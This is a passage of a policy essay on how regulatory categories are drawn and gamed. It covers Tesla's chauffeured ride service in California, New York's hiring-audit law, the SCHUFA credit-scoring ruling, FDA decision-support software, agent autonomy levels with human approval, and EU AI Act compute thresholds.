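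A person in the driver's seat doesn't by itself keep a car out of the more heavily regulated category. The CPUC also has "drivered" programmes for autonomous vehicles that carry a safety driver. A Level 4 car with a safety driver belongs in one of these programmes and a Level 2 car with a driver doesn't, though a passenger might not notice any difference. SAE's standard bases the level on how the manufacturer designed the feature to be used, so the manufacturer's own description matters a lot. Tesla's description has been inconsistent. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* quotes app terms telling Californians that they would ride with a "safety driver", the label that Tsen rejected.

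Companies in the autonomous vehicle programmes must send data to the CPUC every quarter. Those in the full deployment programme, such as Waymo, have to give more detail than those running pilots. The reports cover trip times, locations, miles travelled and incidents, as well as "stoppage events", in which a car is stuck for two minutes or more and needs outside help. Tesla doesn't have to report any of this to the CPUC.

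### The argument over Tesla's data

Waymo asked the CPUC to extend the quarterly reports to companies that carry passengers in Level 2 cars. Tesla (2025) replied that the technologies are different in kind, since a human driver has to supervise a Level 2 car and be ready to take control at all times. It also argued that the reports would give the CPUC too much data of little value and might discourage companies from using software that saves lives. The CPUC can already ask for information about a particular trip, and federal rules require reports of serious Level 2 crashes.

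A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 gave Tesla some support, because it showed the value of a driver who can decide when to cross an intersection if the traffic lights are out. Many lights went dark, and Waymo's cars sent remote staff more requests for confirmation at intersections than they could handle. Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stoppage events that day in the affected area, where 829 of its cars had operated. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its cars had completed every ride without interruption.

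But these two statements also show how the category changes what a company has to report. Waymo has to record its count all year, using a measure that the CPUC defined. For Tesla, the CPUC has one sentence in a filing. The federal crash reports don't fill the gap, because they count crashes but not miles driven, and a crash rate needs both. Tesla says a driver is seven times less likely to have an accident with its software switched on, and Electrek asks why, if so, the company resists reporting data that would prove it.

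Waymo has its own interest here, since it already pays for this reporting and would like a competitor to pay too. Lyft, a rival, disagreed with Waymo and wanted Level 2 cars to stay outside the autonomous vehicle programme because state law doesn't class them as autonomous.

The companies also disagree about what passengers should be told. Waymo wants carriers to get a rider's consent before any Level 2 trip and wants to bar them from calling such a service "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Uber also asked for rules on labels. Tesla accepts driver training and advance notice to passengers, but considers naming rules redundant because California already bans misleading advertising. EVXL describes this as a fight for the right to use all three words, which overstates what Tesla wrote. Tesla's position is still awkward, because it relies on the driver to stay in the more lightly regulated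 category while using the name "Robotaxi" to sell rides. The DMV has separately accused Tesla of false advertising over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving", and Gizmodo reports that Tesla is suing to reverse the DMV's ruling.

Tesla objects to asking for consent because, it argues, the decision to switch on a Level 2 system belongs to the driver, whose judgement shouldn't depend on the passenger. Yet it tells customers when they sign up that the software will conduct their ride. If the company has already promised the software, it isn't clear how free a driver is to leave it off, although Tesla does say that the driver should respect a passenger's request for manual driving.

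As of December 2026, the CPUC still treats Tesla's service as chauffeured. The CPUC (2025) included driver-assistance systems in the rulemaking it opened in August 2025, and asked whether carriers using them should train drivers, inform passengers or buy more insurance. Its *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a draft from September, covers other matters, such as airports and permit reinstatement, and leaves the proceeding open. Hale (2026) reports in *California Lets Robotaxi Services Serve Airports* that the commission has since voted 5–0 to let robotaxis serve airports, but only companies with an autonomous vehicle permit can use that rule.

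Nothing in this record proves that Tesla kept its software at Level 2 to avoid reporting. According to Gizmodo, Tsen said the technology isn't advanced enough for a higher level. Tesla also seeks the more heavily regulated category where it wants to run cars without drivers. In August 2026 Nevada authorised it to operate up to 5,000 fully autonomous vehicles around Las Vegas (Nevada Department of Business & Industry, *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications*, 2026). The case is better evidence of a badly placed reporting duty than of category arbitrage. A Level 2 car's safety depends on how attentively its driver supervises it, yet California collects the least data about these cars. Waymo's proposal would only partly help, because none of the quarterly report items Tesla lists records how often a driver has to take over.

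### New York's hiring law and the missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for a job or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool in advance. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups.

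The law applies only if the employer uses the tool's output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined this phrase narrowly, to cover only employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives the software's score the same weight as several other factors.

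A software score can influence a decision more than its formal weight suggests. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by averaging a software score, an interview mark and a reference check, each out of 100 and each counting for a third. Interviewers are polite, so nearly all their marks lie between 70 and 80, while the software's scores run from 20 to 95. The interview can then move an applicant's average by about 3 points and the software can move it by 25, so the software largely determines the ranking.

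Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested how the law worked in practice. For *Null Compliance*, they had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, roughly as a job applicant would. The students found 18 published audits, fewer than one for every twenty employers, and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

The study doesn't show that all 373 employers broke the law. Some may use no such software. Others may use it in a way the definition leaves out, or may have published an audit where the students couldn't find it. Some are probably in breach. In each case, an outsider finds no audit and can't tell why. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this. The employer decides whether its tool substantially assists a decision, and it doesn't have to publish its reasons or even disclose that it considered the question.

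In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. They faced some of the same uncertainty as the students, so some of the 17 may not be violations. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the department hadn't checked very carefully.

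The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these tools. When the auditors called the city's helpline to report a problem with one, three-quarters of their test calls never reached the right place. Even a working helpline would help only to a limited extent, because applicants rarely know that software has ranked them, let alone how much weight the recruiter gave the ranking.

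### When a score counts as the decision

The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite approach in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

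EU data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. SCHUFA argued that neither it nor the lender made such a decision, because SCHUFA only calculated a score automatically and a human employee was involved in the lender's decision. The lender also couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it.

In December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation, companies could avoid the restriction by splitting the process in two.

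This reasoning addresses the problem of the nominal human. The deciding factor was how strongly the lender's decisions followed the score, not whether its employee had the formal power to approve a loan. An investigator can check this by comparing the scores with the lender's decisions.

The court didn't give a percentage for "draws strongly", so a lender that follows the score in 70% of cases can still argue that it doesn't meet the test. The ruling also makes the credit agency's legal position depend on how each lender uses the score, which the agency may not know. The same score could be a decision at one bank and only information at another. The ruling interprets data protection law, not the AI Act, but the Act reaches a similar result for credit scoring because creditworthiness scoring is a listed use and the profiling rule blocks the exemption. The ruling will probably matter more as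 an argument about other listed systems whose providers describe them as preparatory.

### Software that a doctor can check

US medical device law contains an exemption that depends on whether a human *could* review the software's reasoning. Under a provision that Congress passed in 2016, some software that advises clinicians isn't a medical device, so its maker doesn't need clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The software has to meet four conditions:

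- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it.

A program that suggests an antibiotic and shows the guideline and test results behind the suggestion can qualify. A program that finds tumours on a scan fails the first condition, so it can't qualify however carefully a radiologist checks its work. Congress evidently didn't think human review could deal with every kind of risk.

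In its 2022 guidance, the FDA read the exemption strictly. It expected software to offer a list of options, and treated a program that gave one specific recommendation as a device. The agency relaxed this in January 2026. The revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* said the FDA didn't intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is a policy of enforcement discretion. Congress hasn't changed the statute, and later FDA leadership could withdraw the policy more easily than it could get the law changed.

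One sensible argument for the change is that when a patient needs one particular drug, a vendor that adds two unsuitable ones to the list hasn't given the doctor a real choice and may have made an error more likely. But a single answer is easier to accept without thinking, and only the explanation that comes with it is left to prompt the doctor to disagree.

The exemption requires that the doctor have a real opportunity to review the recommendation, but the doctor doesn't have to review it. A hospital doctor with 30 patients to see may accept every suggestion without reviewing it, and the software keeps its category. The FDA considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth condition because a clinician won't have time for review. A heavy workload can leave just as little time, but the software's maker can't predict it.

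### How much influence is "substantial"?

Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, applied to systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The law defined a substantial factor as any AI-generated factor that assists in making the decision and is *capable of altering* the outcome. This is broader than the everyday meaning, because a small factor can meet the definition if the decision is close.

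Business groups complained that this wording covered almost any software a decision-maker looked at. Consumer advocates feared that narrower wording would let companies escape the law by having somebody sign off on the computer's choices. Both objections were correct. The legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 while the argument continued, and in 2026 lawmakers turned to a different test, whether the technology "materially influences" the decision. That is close to the language of Article 6(3), and it also leaves open how much influence is enough.

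For example, an employer might give a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 35% and references 25%, then change the weights to a third each. The table shows how each test would treat the score, ignoring that some of these rules don't cover private employers or hiring.

| Test | Software counts for 40% | Software counts for a third | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, "substantially assist or replace" | Covered | Not covered, unless it overrules other findings | The weight the employer assigns |
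| Colorado in 2024, "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered | Whether the score could change the result |
| US federal agencies, "a principal basis" | Arguable | Arguable, but weaker | The agency's judgement of its importance |
| SCHUFA, "draws strongly" | Depends on practice | Depends on practice | How closely outcomes follow the score |

The New York test is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to avoid, because an employer can leave the category by editing a spreadsheet. Colorado's wording is hard to avoid by adding a nominal human reviewer, because a score that could change the result still counts if a person approves it. However, it also covers tools with little real influence. The SCHUFA test tracks the actual risk most closely, but nobody can apply it properly until there are outcomes to examine. The federal wording leaves the most to the judgement of the organisation using the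 tool, which helps explain why agencies cited it so often in the downgrades that Brookings studied.

### Autonomy levels for AI agents

AI agents make this question more pressing, because an agent can take hundreds of actions on one instruction. Several researchers have proposed autonomy levels for agents, similar to those for cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels based on the user's role.

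| Level | The user's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user directs the work and the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and either can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks for approval of risky or specified actions |
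| 5 | Observer | The agent works alone and the user can watch or stop it |

The scheme treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability. A very capable agent can be at Level 1 if its developer makes it wait for instructions, and a weak one can be at Level 5. Feng and colleagues suggest that an independent body could issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent can operate. Other developers could then consider the certificate when connecting their own agents to that agent.

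Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, fills in the payment and asks an employee to approve it. The employee gets 400 requests a day and has learned that nearly all of them are fine, so he approves the whole batch in 20 minutes, or three seconds each, without opening the invoices. One day a fraudster sends an invoice with a changed bank account number. The agent prepares the payment and the employee approves it.

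This agent is at most Level 4 by design, because it can't pay anyone without approval. In practice, the employee is a fairly inattentive observer, and the payments would have been the same at Level 5, apart from a short delay. If a law attached heavier duties to Level 5, the approval button would move the agent into the lighter category without changing the risk.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests may have deserved approval, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But someone who has approved the last 50 requests has little reason to read the next one closely. Asking for approval of every step therefore looks stricter than asking only about the few steps that matter, but can produce weaker control.

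The scheme is defensible because a certifier has to rate an agent before many people use it, when there is little but the design to examine. Customers can also learn from a rating based on design what the agent allows them to control. The rating becomes misleading only if a regulator takes it as proof that customers actually exercise that control.

### Evidence that the human is in control

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government software, and found that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it can also lend legitimacy to flawed tools. On that view, a human in the process should lower a system's category only if there is evidence that the human makes a difference. That evidence should cover all three factors in the formula at the start of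 this section. The factors multiply, so if any one is close to zero, good scores on the other two don't help.

*Time per review* is evidence of r, the share of cases the person really examines. Three seconds isn't enough to read an invoice or a CV. The average can mislead, because a reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 5 cases and one second on each of 95 others averages about 31 seconds. A classifier should therefore ask for the full spread of times and a log of which documents the reviewer opened.

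*Override rates* reflect all three factors, and people often misread them. A reviewer who overturns 0.5% of the tool's outputs might be inattentive, or the tool might be excellent. The override rate becomes informative when compared with the tool's error rate. If testing shows that the tool gets 50 of every 1,000 cases wrong, and reviewers overturn only 5, at least 45 errors get through, so the product of r, d and a can't be more than 0.1.

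A company that doesn't know its tool's error rate can have an expert recheck a random sample of approved cases. It can also add cases with known mistakes and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners check. This method is harder to fool than a minimum reviewing time, which an employee can meet by leaving a case open on screen without reading it.

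A job description that gives the recruiter the final say doesn't establish *authority to refuse* if the recruiter has to write a report for each disagreement, or misses a target by slowing down. Better evidence is a list of cases in which reviewers said no, the refusal stood and nobody was penalized for it. California's privacy regulator has included part of this in its rules on automated decisions, which count human involvement only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

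The requirement for other information is especially important because a loan officer who sees only a credit score has no basis for disagreeing with it, however much time and authority the bank provides. One useful check is to have reviewers record their own view of some cases before they see the tool's answer. If they nearly always change their view to match the tool's, the tool is making the decision.

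Answering these questions for Tesla would require the number of takeovers per mile, records from the cameras that monitor the driver's attention, and proof that drivers can leave the software off without a penalty. For the payment agent, the approval log would probably be enough to answer them in a few minutes.

Most of this evidence exists only once people are using the system, and a provider under the AI Act has to classify its product before then. It can run a trial with realistic workloads, but it can't know how tired its customers' staff will be in a year. A classification that depends on human review is therefore a prediction about how people will behave, and the provider should keep records that would show whether the prediction was right.

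## Classifying a model by training compute

A general-purpose model can't be classified by its intended purpose, so legislators based the AI Act's stricter tier for these models on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. They chose this measure because a developer knows it early.

A developer has to reserve thousands of chips before a large training run, so it can estimate the compute in advance and check that estimate against its records afterwards. It can't test what the model can do until the model exists.

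Compute also roughly tracks capability. Researchers had found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its performance. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models and computing power, estimates in an article written with Google DeepMind policy staff that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of a model's training compute when the EU drafted the Act. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers who used more compute for pre-training got larger models trained on more data, and those models were reliably more capable.

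### The dispute over tiers in 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. In June 2023, after the success of ChatGPT, the European Parliament asked for duties on all "foundation models", then the usual name for large models that companies adapt to many tasks. Spain, which chaired the Council in the second half of that year, worked on a compromise with light duties for most of these models and stricter ones for the most capable.

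France, Germany and Italy opposed this in November 2023. In a joint paper, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology, and proposed that developers follow codes of conduct instead. Developers would have had to publish model cards, but would at first have faced no penalties for breaking the codes.

Many observers linked the French position to Mistral AI, a Paris company founded that spring that had already become Europe's best-known developer of language models. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued publicly that the Act should regulate products and not the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it, which critics called a conflict of interest. Germany also had a developer to protect, Aleph Alpha.

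The three governments reasonably worried that strict duties could burden young European companies more than the American ones they were trying to catch up with. But if the developer has no duties, the work of dealing with a model's flaws falls to the much smaller firms that build products on it, and they can't retrain the model or see how it was made.

Parliament's negotiators refused to give up rules for models, and the December 2023 deal kept both tiers, with the boundary at 10^25 FLOP. Only a handful of models had passed that boundary by then, including OpenAI's GPT-4, which Epoch AI puts at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in its list of models above the threshold.

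Mistral soon reached the boundary too. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, released in February 2024, took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch AI derived this rough figure from the training cost and the rental price of chips, so the true number could be on either side of the boundary. Mistral announced the model together with a Microsoft partnership, which annoyed some members of Parliament who had heard Mistral described as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

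### The two thresholds

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can do a wide range of tasks competently. A small developer can't easily check its model against this definition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore add a numerical test, under which a model probably belongs in the category if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

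The Commission based the number on the compute developers typically use to train a model with about a billion parameters (its adjustable values) on a large amount of data. The eight models the Commission examined had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, and training them took from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The consultation draft had proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised the number after deciding that some of its original example models, which universities and non-profit groups had trained purely for research, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

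The 10^23 FLOP figure is only an indicator that a model is general-purpose. A model that only transcribes speech or only plays chess isn't general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. A model trained with less compute than the figure can still qualify if it is unusually versatile.

| | 10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| What it indicates | The model is general-purpose | The model poses systemic risk |
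| Where it comes from | The Commission's guidelines, which don't bind the courts | Article 51(2) of the Act |
| Which compute counts | Only compute that directly updates the model's parameters | In principle, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities |
| Exceptions | In both directions, depending on what the model can do | The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate smaller models |

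Under the EU AI Act, a model belongs in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The capability standard therefore rises as the best models improve, but the compute threshold stays fixed until the Commission changes it.

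### Working out the number

For a standard large language model, the Commission accepts a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model learns from. The factor of six is approximate. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes the token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the parameter.

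Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is below the line. To cross it, the developer would have to train the same model on about 24 trillion tokens. A model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, is well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

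Someone can misclassify a model by accident if they count all its parameters when only some are active. The formula works for "dense" models, in which every parameter handles every token. Many newer models are divided into parts called experts and send each token through only a few of them. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which about 37 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 with the active parameters, a third of the threshold, but 6.0 × 10^25 with the total, which would wrongly put the model well inside the heavier tier.

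A developer can also estimate training compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they reached (their utilisation). Suppose 5,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second run for 60 days. At 40% utilisation, the training takes 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP and the model is above the line. At 35%, it takes 9.1 × 10^24 FLOP and the model is below. Anyone checking the estimate should therefore ask for the measured utilisation, since a planning assumption can easily be off by five percentage points.

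The Commission lets a provider estimate training compute by any method it believes is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 can therefore stand for a true figure anywhere between 5.6 × 10^24 and 1.04 × 10^25. A provider with two defensible methods has a reason to choose the one that gives the lower result. But it must write down its method and assumptions, so an investigator can test them.

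A provider whose model is below the compute threshold doesn't have to notify anybody. Its technical documentation should cover the computational resources used, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and the AI Office can ask to see it. Providers of open-source models below the threshold don't have to keep that documentation. Outsiders can count the parameters of such a model, but they have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens.

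### What counts towards 10^25

The Act refers to *cumulative* compute, and Recital 111 includes compute used to improve the model before release, such as by generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more specialised dataset). The European Commission specified in more detail what to count.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the model's parameters | Yes |
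| Generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges or builds into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns from | No |
| Training a reward model, which scores the new model's answers during training | No |
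| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Research that only teaches the staff how to train better | No |

All operations count equally, so a developer can't lower the total by calculating with less precise numbers. Developers also don't have to cut back on safety tests to stay below the threshold, because evaluations don't count.

The rule on synthetic data can decide a model's category. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model uses a 405-billion-parameter model to write 5 trillion tokens of practice material, keeps the best trillion and includes them among its 15 trillion training tokens. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the practice material costs

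2 × (405 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 4.05 × 10^24 FLOP

Adding this to the 6.3 × 10^24 for training gives 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold. If the developer counted only the trillion tokens it kept, the total would be 7.1 × 10^24. The Commission ruled this out by counting discarded data too, reasoning that the developer needed all of the data to find the best part.

The same developer could apparently get back below the threshold by publishing the practice material. The Commission leaves out public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but that reason doesn't apply to data the developer generated itself. Publishing would give the material to competitors, so few companies are likely to do it just to save on compliance. Still, it would change the final sum by almost 40% without changing the model.

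### Learning from a larger model

The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability, and distillation shows why. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" instead of learning everything from raw text. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to Epoch AI. Meta used the technique to train the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a much larger model, Behemoth. Epoch AI estimates Behemoth's training compute at 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its list of models above the threshold doesn't include the smaller two.

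In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) warn that a company could train a teacher model above the compute threshold, never release it, and sell a student model distilled from it that stays below the threshold. When they wrote, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines, and the Act left open whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. The Commission has since said that it need not, so the official counting method now allows this route. The company would still have to argue that the unreleased teacher is itself outside the Act, and it is uncertain whether the Act covers models used inside a company.

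Pistillo and Villalobos offer two fixes. The law could put every student model in the stricter tier if its teacher model is above the compute threshold, or it could lower the threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP for models made by reusing others.

Putting every student model in the heavier tier would stop the hidden-teacher strategy, but it would also catch many harmless models. Training a 3-billion-parameter phone model on 5 trillion tokens takes only 9 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the indicator for a general-purpose model. Yet the model would inherit its teacher's category, however little of the teacher's ability it had acquired.

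Lowering the threshold is more proportionate, but the evidence for a tenfold reduction is weak. Part of it comes from student models that are about ten times smaller than their teachers but may not be as good. The compute saving should be measured against an equally good model trained from scratch. In the distillation data that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, that saving is at most 60%, which would justify a threshold of about 4 × 10^24. Their other tenfold savings come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, and may not apply to language models.

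### Building on an earlier model

A developer can also enlarge a model that it has already trained by adding new, untrained parameters and continuing training. The larger model learns faster because part of it already works. In the experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos collected, this method used 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch.

The Commission's method of counting compute solves part of this problem. A developer can't train a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, expand it with another 6 × 10^24 and report only the compute used for the expansion, because the compute behind reused parameters counts too. But if the two runs total 8 × 10^24, the expanded model stays in the lighter tier even if a model trained from scratch would have needed 1.6 × 10^25 to perform as well. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^24, or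 to 2 × 10^24 to be safe.

The proposed fixes for reuse and expansion lose some of the simplicity that made compute attractive, because an inspector would have to establish how the developer made the model before knowing which number applies. Developers also combine these techniques, and nobody has measured the compute savings for every combination.

### Reasoning training

In reasoning training, a model practises solving problems step by step, usually with rewards for correct answers. It happens after pre-training and counts towards total training compute, but an operation used for it can add far more capability than one used for pre-training.

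Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest level of a mathematics test, the scores were 50% and 95%. Epoch AI thinks o1's additional training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. OpenAI has not confirmed that it built o1 on GPT-4o, and o1 also takes longer on each answer, so training alone doesn't explain the whole gain.

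The starting point is more certain for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as its base model's pre-training.

If a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and then uses 10% more compute for reasoning training, the total rises to 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP and the model stays in the same category, although it may have become much better at mathematics and programming. The total counts both kinds of training equally even though they aren't interchangeable.

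These results also count against a fix that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for the United States. An executive order there, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 operations without specifying whether fine-tuning counted. They would count fine-tuning only if it used more than 15% of the original training compute. They based this figure on a scaling law for pre-training, under which a model needs 14.4% more compute to improve by 2%, enough to stand out from random variation. Epoch AI estimates that the training that produced o1 would have fallen below 15%, so the rule would have excluded one of the largest jumps in ability of that period. The EU's approach is better here because it counts all such training from the first operation.

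In its article, Epoch AI found that the compute spent on reasoning training was then growing about tenfold every three to five months. If reasoning training comes to take up most of a model's compute, total training compute will rise and fewer such models will fall below the threshold, but the total will still be a worse guide to capability than it was in 2023.

### Compute spent at run time

A model can also perform better by using more compute on each answer, for example by generating 1,000 solutions to a programming problem and picking the best. This compute doesn't count as training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on an answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, the gains mostly level off, except in mathematics and programming.

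One proposal is to convert the extra run-time compute into training compute. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute on each request would count as a 10^26 FLOP model and fall into the more heavily regulated tier.

This would be hard to apply. A customer can often choose how long a model works on a question, so the same model would belong in different tiers at different settings. The developer of an open model has no control over the setting. The category would also depend on what happens after release, and lawmakers chose compute largely because they didn't want to wait until then to classify a model. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves doubt that many companies would use this route to avoid the rules, because it makes every answer more expensive.

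Tools can also make a model more capable without adding to its training compute. OpenAI's o3 model scored much higher with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a language model much better at programming by giving it access to files and other software.

### Do developers stay below the line on purpose?

Pistillo and Villalobos show that developers could use these techniques to stay below a threshold, but neither they nor Epoch AI gives an example of a company that did.

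Using these techniques doesn't show that a developer is trying to avoid the compute threshold. Companies distil models mainly because small models are faster and cheaper to run, and they would do so without the AI Act. An internal plan that sets a compute budget of 9.9 × 10^24 floating-point operations and gives the Act as the reason would be convincing evidence of category arbitrage. So would an unusually large number of models just below the threshold and few just above it.

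The published estimates don't show such a gap above the line. Epoch AI lists six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, including Mistral Large, Huawei's Pangu Ultra and two from the American company Inflection. This is weak evidence that developers aren't avoiding the line, because all six models came out before the duties began to apply in August 2025, and several of the developers may not have been thinking about Europe.

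Outsiders would struggle to tell whether models are crowded just below the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Inflection said only that one of its models used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but Epoch AI placed the model above the threshold because it outperformed a predecessor at 10^25. When developers publish no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from test scores. For models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. An error of that size would hide any crowding just below the threshold, so only the AI Office, with access to training records, could find it.

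The incentive also varies a lot between companies. The Future Society estimated that the duties cost a leading developer little compared with training, and such a developer would lose customers if it held back its best model. A company that releases open models has a stronger incentive, because it can no longer use the open-source exemption above the threshold. If any developer is designing models to stay below the threshold, it is more likely to be one that releases open models, has a small legal department and plans a model near 10^25.

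### More ordinary models above the line every year

A fixed threshold also fails in the opposite direction, by covering models that are no longer near the frontier. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing by a factor of about 4.6 a year, or nearly a hundredfold every three years, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). A model trained with 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier in 2023. By February 2025, xAI's Grok-3 had used an estimated 46 times as much.

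Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. They projected the world's total AI compute, assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training models for release, and divided that share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023.

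By their count, about 30 models were above the line in April 2025. Epoch AI listed 33 in mid-2025, plus 22 more that it believed were below the line but couldn't rule out. The median forecast is therefore five times the 2025 count, or about 37 new models a year. The number has certainly grown since 2025, but there is no equally careful count for late 2026. In April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, which would fit the forecast.

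Not all of these models will come under the Act. Kumar and Manning point out that some will be available only in other countries, such as China. They also thought that the Act might not cover image and video generators, or models already on sale before August 2025. Those two exceptions now matter much less, because the Commission includes generators that work from text, and providers of the older models have to comply by August 2027. The forecast could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that modify another company's model so heavily that they become providers themselves, and because it relies on a database of well-known models, which probably misses some of the others.

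Reviewing 165 files, some with arguments for an exception, would require a much larger staff. Every provider with a model above the compute threshold must also assess and reduce systemic risks, even if the model is quite ordinary by then.

Such a provider can try to rebut the presumption. The European Commission wants evidence of what the model can do, such as test results or forecasts based on scaling laws, and considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. It does not accept safeguards as an argument, because in its view a model that needs them still poses the risk. The duties apply until the Commission tells the provider that it accepts the arguments. In 2028, the provider of a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP should be able to show fairly easily that the model is far behind the best models, but dozens of providers would be making the same case, and the Commission would have to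 answer each one.

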